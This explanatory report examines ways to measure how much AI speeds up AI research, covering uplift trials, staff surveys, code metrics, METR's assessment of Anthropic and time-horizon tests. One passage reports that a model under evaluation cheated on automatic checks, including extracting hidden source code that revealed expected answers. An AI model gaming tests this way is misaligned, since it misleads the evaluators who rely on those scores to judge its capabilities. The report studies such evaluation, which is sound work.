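A week of practice followed by a one-day trial gives a slightly higher uplift figure than two full weeks of measuring beginners, and takes 48 hours instead of 80. Practice also takes fewer resources than measurement, because nobody has to grade it and researchers can practise on their own projects.

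Researchers at a frontier company start ahead of this imaginary user because much of what they learned with the previous model will carry over to the new one. But if the comparison arm uses the previous model, its members will already be experts with their tool while the other arm is still learning to use the new one, so the trial will understate how much better the new model is.

The relevant point on the learning curve depends on the decision. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues complained that people fail to distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they would do after a few more years of practice. Anthropic's acceleration threshold covers both observed and expected progress, so the company needs an estimate of uplift for practised users. A company could measure the same people after 10, 40 and 80 hours of practice, using new tasks each time. If uplift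 is still rising at 80 hours, the 80-hour figure is probably too low as a forecast.

### Counting back from the release date

The timetable below works backwards from the release. It compares a trial of one-day tasks after 40 hours of practice with a trial of two-week tasks after 100 hours of practice. The durations are fairly optimistic assumptions.

| Step | Latest start, one-day tasks | Latest start, two-week tasks |
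|---|---|---|
| Decide what to do and act on it | 1 week before release | 1 week before release |
| Grade and analyse the work | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Run the measured tasks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Let participants practise with the model | 4 weeks | 7.5 weeks |

If each person does one two-week task in each condition, the second plan grows to 9.5 weeks. Recruitment, ethics approval and a rehearsal don't appear in the table because the company can complete them earlier, using the previous model.

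One week is enough time to act on the result only if the safeguards already exist. METR's post estimates that the filters companies use to block help with weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build. It advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows the safeguards are needed, and to think in advance about which results would trigger their use.

Outside evaluators often get less than four weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest list of access times, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. It covers only models for which someone disclosed the length of access, so it may not be typical. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it expected developing the necessary experiments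 to take too long. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 would also have been too short for either plan.

The longest recent window on the list was for GPT-5. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Four weeks is just enough for the plan with one-day tasks if nothing goes wrong.

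Starting earlier usually means testing an unfinished version of the model. As Paskov and colleagues explain, if an update reaches all participants at the same time, the comparison can remain fair, but the result describes a changing system instead of one model. If the update reaches only some of them, the comparison may also be biased. Both risks grow with the length of the trial.

### The Active Site trial

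A large biology trial shows how long the work takes. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked alone for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

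The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models, but too few people completed all three core tasks to rule out a moderate one.

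All participants had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, yet 40% of those given AI never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. METR's post gives this as an example of how users may be slow to learn what a model can do. But it is weak evidence that these participants did worse as a result, because Hong and colleagues found that people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, nor were people who used the models more.

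Opinions of AI also changed unexpectedly. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. However, METR's first trial showed that such opinions can be a poor guide to actual performance.

Four frontier models launched while the trial was running. Active Site gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Participants had little time to learn to use these two models, and the result can't be attributed to any single model. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. A company could circulate a preliminary result much sooner, but careful analysis and writing can add months to a study after the laboratory work ends.

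The trial cost $1.9 million. METR's post compares this with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and concludes that money is less of an obstacle than people assume. The main barrier is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who are very good at operations. Four people worked full-time for over a year to design and rehearse the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval, recruit 153 participants and keep the study running for eight weeks. Staff also have to work out how to teach beginners to use each new model, and how to find the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. The organiser thinks a practised team could work faster without losing rigour, but few such teams exist.

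According to the same post, trials with experts will probably be substantially harder. It refers to teams of specialists working on new weapons designs, but two of its three reasons apply equally to AI researchers. Experts are harder to recruit than beginners, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established laboratory procedure. The third reason is the oversight that dangerous biology requires. A trial with AI researchers would need neither that oversight nor a wet laboratory, but it would have to protect an unreleased model and the company's code. It would also need organisers who understand both experiments and AI research, and a frontier company may prefer to have them work on its models.

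### Keeping a trial ready between releases

With a standing panel, the company would not have to recruit researchers before each release. It would sign up a group once, measure how fast they work, keep them in practice with each new model, and call on them when a release approaches. METR has had something like a partial panel, since ten of its original 16 developers also took part in the second trial. One developer it asked to return felt "torn" between helping the research and using AI.

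If a company kept the same share of its panel each time, 40 members would shrink to 25 in the second round, 16 in the third and 10 in the fourth. Better pay than METR offered in its second trial might slow the losses. Those who stayed would still become less typical of their colleagues, because they would have far more practice at trial tasks and the heaviest users of AI might leave first. The company would have to keep adding members and compare their results with those of existing members.

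Rolling enrolment means recruiting participants continually instead of using a fixed group. A footnote in METR's post suggests a "continuous" trial that recruits new participants and observes them as new models come out. The organisers would never have to start from scratch and could add a new model on the day it became available.

A trial that enrolls people over several months would still need a comparison arm running at the same time. If people who joined in March used the old model and people who joined in June used the new one, the difference would include three months of better tools and growing skill. The trial may also be too slow. At ten one-day attempts a week, a trial that needs 74 attempts takes more than seven weeks, about as long as Active Site's trial, and the next model may arrive before the arms are full. At twenty a week, it would take less than four weeks.

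METR accepts that a full trial can't precede every release. Its main proposal is to run in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, separately from the release schedule, and use them to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. If a quick test showed a 1.8x speed-up for a model and the full trial showed 1.3x, the company would know to discount the next quick result, but not by how much, because the gap could differ for a model with different strengths. At two trials a year, it would have only four such comparisons after two years.

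The post adds that once the participants are in place, including another model takes little extra effort. That was true for Active Site because the models shared a single arm. A company that wants a separate figure for each model needs more participants for each one, and expert researchers are the scarcest resource. Results may also come late, since a model released just after one trial begins could be in use for six months before the next begins, and for eight months before that trial ends if it lasts eight weeks.

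### Starting the clock at first internal use

A company can gain several weeks by starting the trial when its own staff first get the model. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, finds that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. According to hugobowne, who summarised Anthropic's documentation, the company made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. Anthropic's *System Card*, the report that accompanied the model, is dated 7 April 2026. Those six weeks would have covered the plan with one-day tasks, with two weeks to spare, but not the plan with two-week tasks.

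For most dangers, release is the natural deadline, because outsiders can't misuse a model before they have access to it. But a model can speed up AI research as soon as the company starts using it internally. Six weeks of internal use bring almost two extra weeks of progress if the model makes the company's research 1.3 times as fast, and six extra weeks if it doubles the pace. Release adds some risk, since researchers at rival companies can then use the model too, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* concentrates on internal development, including how much automation speeds up capability growth inside the company.

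The staggered launch described earlier fits this starting point well. Suppose a randomly chosen third of the teams gets the model in the first week, another third two weeks later and the last third after four. At the end of the fourth week, the company can compare teams with four weeks of practice, two weeks and none, all working in the same month with the same surrounding software. This would show whether the gain grows with experience, which a one-day trial can't. The delay would also slow the company's research a little. Managers may see this as a drawback, but it is also a precaution, because fewer people would be using a model whose effect on the pace of research nobody has measured.

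The remaining option is to release the model and run the trial afterwards. METR's post limits its twice-yearly scheme to releases that the company can meaningfully reverse. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards when a later trial finds a danger, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, can't withdraw them. The scheme also fails if the possible harm in those months is too great.

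Acceleration is only partly reversible even when the model never leaves the company. Managers can withdraw the model, but researchers will remember the training methods they found with it and may already be using them to train its successor. To keep the decision open, the company would have to restrict such uses from the first day of internal access until the trial is finished, giving up some of the speed that made the model attractive.

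## Using staff surveys and company records instead of a trial

Developers have quicker ways to estimate uplift than a trial. They can ask staff how much AI helps them or look at figures the company already collects, such as the amount of code it adds and its models' benchmark scores. Anthropic has used both kinds of evidence to judge whether it has reached its acceleration threshold. In autumn 2026 METR checked that judgement from inside the company and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold months earlier.

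### Asking staff how much AI helps them

Anthropic's staff have given higher estimates with each generation of models. METR lists the sample sizes of the first two surveys below, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the third.

| Model | Who answered | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 people, in a poll on the company's chat system | About 4x |
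| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | Staff voting with emoji in informal chat polls | About 12x on average |

A median of 2x with a mean above 3x implies that a few people gave very high answers. If 15 people answered 2x and three answered 10x, for example, the mean would be 3.3x. A poll of 130 people is less sensitive to a few enthusiasts, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most respondents share. Commenters in a discussion that wunan started on the forum LessWrong doubted the Opus 4.5 figures for this reason, citing METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

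METR's first trial is still the only study METR knows of that both measured people's speed-up and asked the same people to estimate it. The developers in it overestimated their speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by as much, their 4x estimate for Mythos Preview would correspond to an actual speed-up of 2.7x. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, and nobody has measured the error in the Anthropic staff's estimate.

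The fourfold figure also depends on what people thought they were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out a literal reading, in which Anthropic would do equally well without any AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Someone who finishes coding tasks in a quarter of the time could honestly answer "4x" without meaning that the rest of their work is also four times as fast.

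METR tested the effect of question wording in its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the three value questions.

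The low-value "Cadillac tasks" described earlier can produce such a gap. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the speed-up is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9x, even if the website hardly matters and AI helps with nothing else. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been counting such tasks in full.

Survey answers can still be inaccurate when the questions are well worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people put their gain at 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

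In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the other evidence was not public. METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because its own tests and the lack of any reported automation supported it.

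For company surveys, METR mainly recommends asking about value, recruiting enough people, and putting the questions to managers or staff who study productivity. Managers see what a whole team delivers and may have less personal stake in feeling fast. Surveying them would come closer to measuring team uplift, though they would still have to imagine how the team would have done without AI.

### Counting code and the work that AI leads

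Company records don't rely on staff members' memories, but they measure activity rather than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

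Kwa used this eightfold rise to estimate that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. That may be generous, because the developers in METR's first trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If those ratios applied at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would represent between 3.1 and 6.6 times as much work.

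Even that would not be the gain in research. Suppose an engineer used to code for two hours of an eight-hour day. AI makes coding four times as fast, so the engineer now spends four hours on it and produces eight times as much code. The time left for everything else, such as planning experiments and reading results, has fallen from six hours to four. The company's records would show the eightfold increase in code but might not show the time lost for other work.

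The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's products and tools, but noted that the figures were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic had filed to go public. An 80% share could mean that the total amount of code has grown fivefold, if people still write as much by hand as before, or that it hasn't grown at all, if Claude only writes code that people used to type themselves.

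*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) covers further metrics that Anthropic published in September 2026. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is closer to research than a count of code is, and a rise of more than fivefold a quarter would be easy to detect with any measure. But Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may count too many projects as led by Claude. If the amount of human-led work stayed the same, the total grew by a factor of about 1.35. It could have grown less if Claude took over existing projects, or more if Claude also sped up the human-led ones.

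### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Benchmark scores avoid some of these problems because they measure the product of the research, a more capable model. They were the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also had staff surveys. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline requests for data. Anthropic let METR use its models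 for free for the work but did not pay it.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
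| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The result also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the benchmark tasks. Alternative assumptions give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

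METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. The method may have understated Anthropic's scores in the earlier period, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, so "twice the earlier pace" may partly reflect a slow baseline. On many of the benchmarks, the best models already answer nearly everything correctly.

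Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased internal models that came after Mythos Preview make that explanation less plausible. METR dated these models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which outsiders would not know from product launches.

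An estimate of the company's overall pace is weak evidence of how much AI helps researchers, because under the square-root rule described earlier, small differences in pace imply much larger differences in labour.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.9x | 2.8x | 7.8x |
| 2.9x | 4.8x | 23x |

METR's range of analyses is compatible with researchers getting anywhere from 1.4 to 23 times as much done. Cotra noticed that staff's estimate of 12x is close to the roughly tenfold gain that a doubled pace would by now require. This agreement is a weak test, because most large numbers would fall within Cotra's range. For example, if the 12x describes speed, and value rises with speed in the same proportion as in METR's survey, the gain in value is between 5.6x and 8x, which is also within the range. METR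 treated the emoji polls as very loose evidence.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. For late 2025 it gave more weight to other factors. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

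If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. By the square-root rule, that requires a sixfold gain in labour, which is so large that a trial could test the claim with very few people. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, about five tasks per arm would usually be enough to rule out a sixfold gain, assuming that completion times vary as much as in METR's first trial. With the larger spread assumed for long research tasks, it would take 13 per arm. The trial would need an arm without AI and a fair sample of the company's research, so recruitment would be harder than the small numbers suggest. The trial would also miss ideas from AI that improve training without saving anyone time.

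Outsiders can't check METR's attribution, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

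Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, since METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and presumably found something persuasive. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team did not all agree about the doubling. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled how large the acceleration was.

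METR also disclosed possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

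### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The question was whether Anthropic had passed the twofold acceleration in its policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company's public risk report of August 2026 described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

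In September, Anthropic still said it saw no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Mowshowitz recalls that that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. At about the same time, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it, and Anthropic made its own determination later that month.

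Anthropic and METR largely agreed on the measurement. A company with an estimate of 1.97x and an error of several tenths in either direction can't tell whether it is above or below 2x. Anthropic treated the threshold as uncrossed until the evidence showed otherwise, while METR was readier to treat it as possibly crossed. METR's approach is better for an early warning, because waiting for clear evidence makes the warning late. Since the policy also counts expected acceleration, an estimate just below 2x and rising should arguably have been enough in August.

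At the time, Anthropic had reasons to either overstate or understate its progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that it was preparing to go public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. Rapid progress might attract investors, but crossing a threshold would bring new obligations.

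Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

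Both companies could be right. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or its slower start may have exaggerated the change. A steady pace at one large developer and a doubled pace at another would also fit METR's lower figure for all developers combined. But the two companies used their own indices and judgements about causes, so their results aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's view may also be shifting. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

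### What happened when developers lost a model

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used an unplanned interruption in model access to get closer to a trial. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export-control directive forced the company to withdraw the model from all customers. The model became available again 19 days later. The developers in the study had no say in the timing, so the interruption removed one common selection effect, in which people choose when to use the better model.

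Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days, using their public pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Claude's coding tool can add the model's name to each request, so Hua could see which model each developer had used. Fable 5's share of the requests was 82% before the suspension and under 1% during it. Most of the developers' work moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

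The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua compared how the merge rate changed in the two groups, so that anything affecting everyone on a given day would cancel out. With access to Fable 5, the share of requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

This is weak evidence that the better model made little difference, because the merge rate had almost no room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, the 297 developers were merging 92.7% of their requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 7.3 points. If Fable 5 had halved the number of requests that failed, the rate would have risen by about 3.7 points, which is inside the interval. At a starting rate of 50%, halving the failures would have added 25 points, which the study would easily have detected.

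The estimate also measures the effect of having access to Fable 5, and the developers used it for only 27% of their requests once it was available again. For requests that used it, Hua estimated a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The upper end exceeds the largest possible gain, 7.3 points, so the data can't rule out that Fable 5 eliminated every failure in those requests.

Developers can also merge changes without anyone else's approval. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The merge rate also doesn't measure how quickly people work. Someone who finishes 20 changes a week and merges 18 has the same rate as someone who finishes 10 and merges 9.

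The number of merged requests per week is more informative because it has no ceiling. Hua measured it around six ordinary model upgrades, comparing developers who switched to the new model with those who did not. Those who switched merged 2.4% more per week (interval: 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more), so a large immediate jump in completed changes is unlikely. Hua also found no sign that people were giving the new models bigger or harder tasks. But these developers chose to switch, and the comparison covers only the first week, before they had much time to learn what the new model could do.

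Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI work that the older model could already do. In an earlier survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Hua's explanation could reconcile the result with METR's pilot, in which Fable 5 gave a 1.8x speed-up over the older Opus 4.6, because the pilot's optimisation task left a stronger model plenty of room to help. Frontier research probably contains more work of that kind than the average public software project, so Hua's result is weak evidence about frontier research.

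### Which evidence arrives before the release

The substitutes differ in when they become available, and in which model they describe.

| Substitute | Earliest useful result | Whose effect it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | After a week or two of internal use | The new model, as staff perceive it |
| Code volume and share of AI-led work | After about a month of internal use | Every model that staff used that month |
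| Pace of benchmark gains | After several new models | The models that helped to build the latest one |
| Customers' activity, as in Hua's study | Weeks after release | The new model, among its customers |

The last column matters most for benchmarks. A company can score a new model long before release, but the score reflects how fast research went while the company was building the model with help from older ones. It doesn't measure how much the new model will speed up later research. Mythos Preview's scores, for instance, are evidence about how much its predecessors sped up Anthropic's research.

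A change in pace also takes time to confirm. Suppose a company finishes an internal model every two months, its index has been rising by 1.25 points a month, and each score has a typical error of two points. If the pace then doubled, the estimate after four months and three models would typically have an interval from 0.9 to 3.1 times the old pace, so the company could not yet rule out that the pace was unchanged. After eight months and five models, the interval would be 1.5 to 2.5 times the old pace. By then, the first of those models might have been on sale for half a year.

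Of the substitutes in the table, only surveys can both cover the right model and be ready in time for a release decision, but they are also the least reliable. A company could make them more useful by asking the same people the same questions at each release and later checking the answers against its records. If managers predicted a 1.5x gain and the number of completed projects barely changed over the next six months, the company would have a reason to trust their next prediction less. However, factors other than the model could hide a real gain or produce a similar one.

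Internal records could be stronger evidence if the company controlled who had the model. Hua's developers stopped using Fable 5 within a day of losing it, so a short interruption is practical. Before releasing a new model, the company could withdraw it from randomly chosen teams for two weeks and count finished experiments instead of merged code. Like the staggered launch described earlier, this would be an uplift trial comparing the new model with the previous one, and it would need only the teams' normal work and data the company already collects.

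## Testing the model alone instead of the team

Withdrawing a model for even two weeks interrupts researchers when a company can hardly spare them. A developer can avoid this by giving the model a research or engineering task to do alone and scoring the result. For some thresholds, this autonomous task test is also more relevant than a trial. Anthropic's replacement threshold and Google DeepMind's automation threshold both concern what a model can do without people.

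### How long a task the model can do

The best-known result of such tests is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that checks the answer. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average.

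The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. The curve has roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and *b* = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

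METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an employee's work. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire, so someone who knew the project would often need less time. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and METR found a substantial drop in performance when it scored the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

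Models can also cheat on automatic checks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

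METR trusted none of these figures. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the time-horizon test contributed little to the decision it was meant to inform.

### A thousand runs in two weeks

The evaluators first connect the new model to software that lets it use tools, and try it on a small set of practice tasks to fix faults unrelated to its ability. They then run every task in a larger set six independent times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR says the runs should take about a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review runs that look like cheating.

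That is still much faster than the four weeks a trial with one-day tasks would need. The evaluators don't have to recruit anyone or wait while participants learn to use the model. They recorded the human times earlier, so nobody has to work without AI in the weeks before the release.

However, repeated runs of one task give less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had a 50% success rate, about two-thirds of the variance came from differences between tasks. Six runs of one task would then give about as much information as 1.4 single runs of different tasks, by the earlier formula for repeated measurements. A test with 31 long tasks, each run six times, would produce 186 runs but only about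 as much information as 43 independent results.

Evaluators can compare a new model with its predecessors if they test every model on the same tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available. A company that wants a consistent record therefore has to keep both its old models and its old tasks.

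The time allowed for each run matters too. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models in a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps. The starting script needs 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. But Fable 5 worked for 8.7 days and Opus 5 for 2.9. After 24 hours they had closed 41% and 36%, so a one-day test would have shown little difference between them and understated what both could do.

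### METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2026, and tested the model on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of the contest with tighter limits. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, used a dataset of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning, which an optimisation contest hardly measures.

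METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess whether Opus 5.5 met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policy, and it described the evaluation as preliminary. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

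The result appeared in the system card, where Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5.1 or slightly better, but still far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic also cited internal measures of the pace of development, which did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. It said external testing was consistent with its conclusion.

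Tests of the model alone are better evidence of whether it can replace researchers than of how much it would speed up their work. If a model can't complete difficult research tasks alone, even with suitable tools and enough time, it can't replace a research staff. To estimate how much the model would speed up the company's work, METR would also have to know which tasks researchers would hand over and what they would do with the time they saved.

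Testing Opus 5.5 alone could not settle whether AI had already accelerated Anthropic's research, because that is a question about the company's recent past. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This doesn't contradict the test results, since a model that can't replace researchers may still speed up their work.

### Strong results where success is clear

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

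Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* compares models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent always runs the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, so it needed about 43% as much for comparable progress. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

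This comparison is demanding because it uses the best human attempt rather than the average one. In Cotra's simple model, making every experiment 2.3 times as efficient would speed up algorithmic progress by the square root of 2.3, or about 1.5x. A company would gain that much only if its own researchers were no better than the best experts in the test and its real experiments resembled the eight tasks.

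### Weaker results on open-ended research

Models do less well when they have to find an original idea. Owen describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one people recently published. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to improve on a strong existing method for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the chip used to train AI, and no internet access. Neither model's training data included the recently published method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

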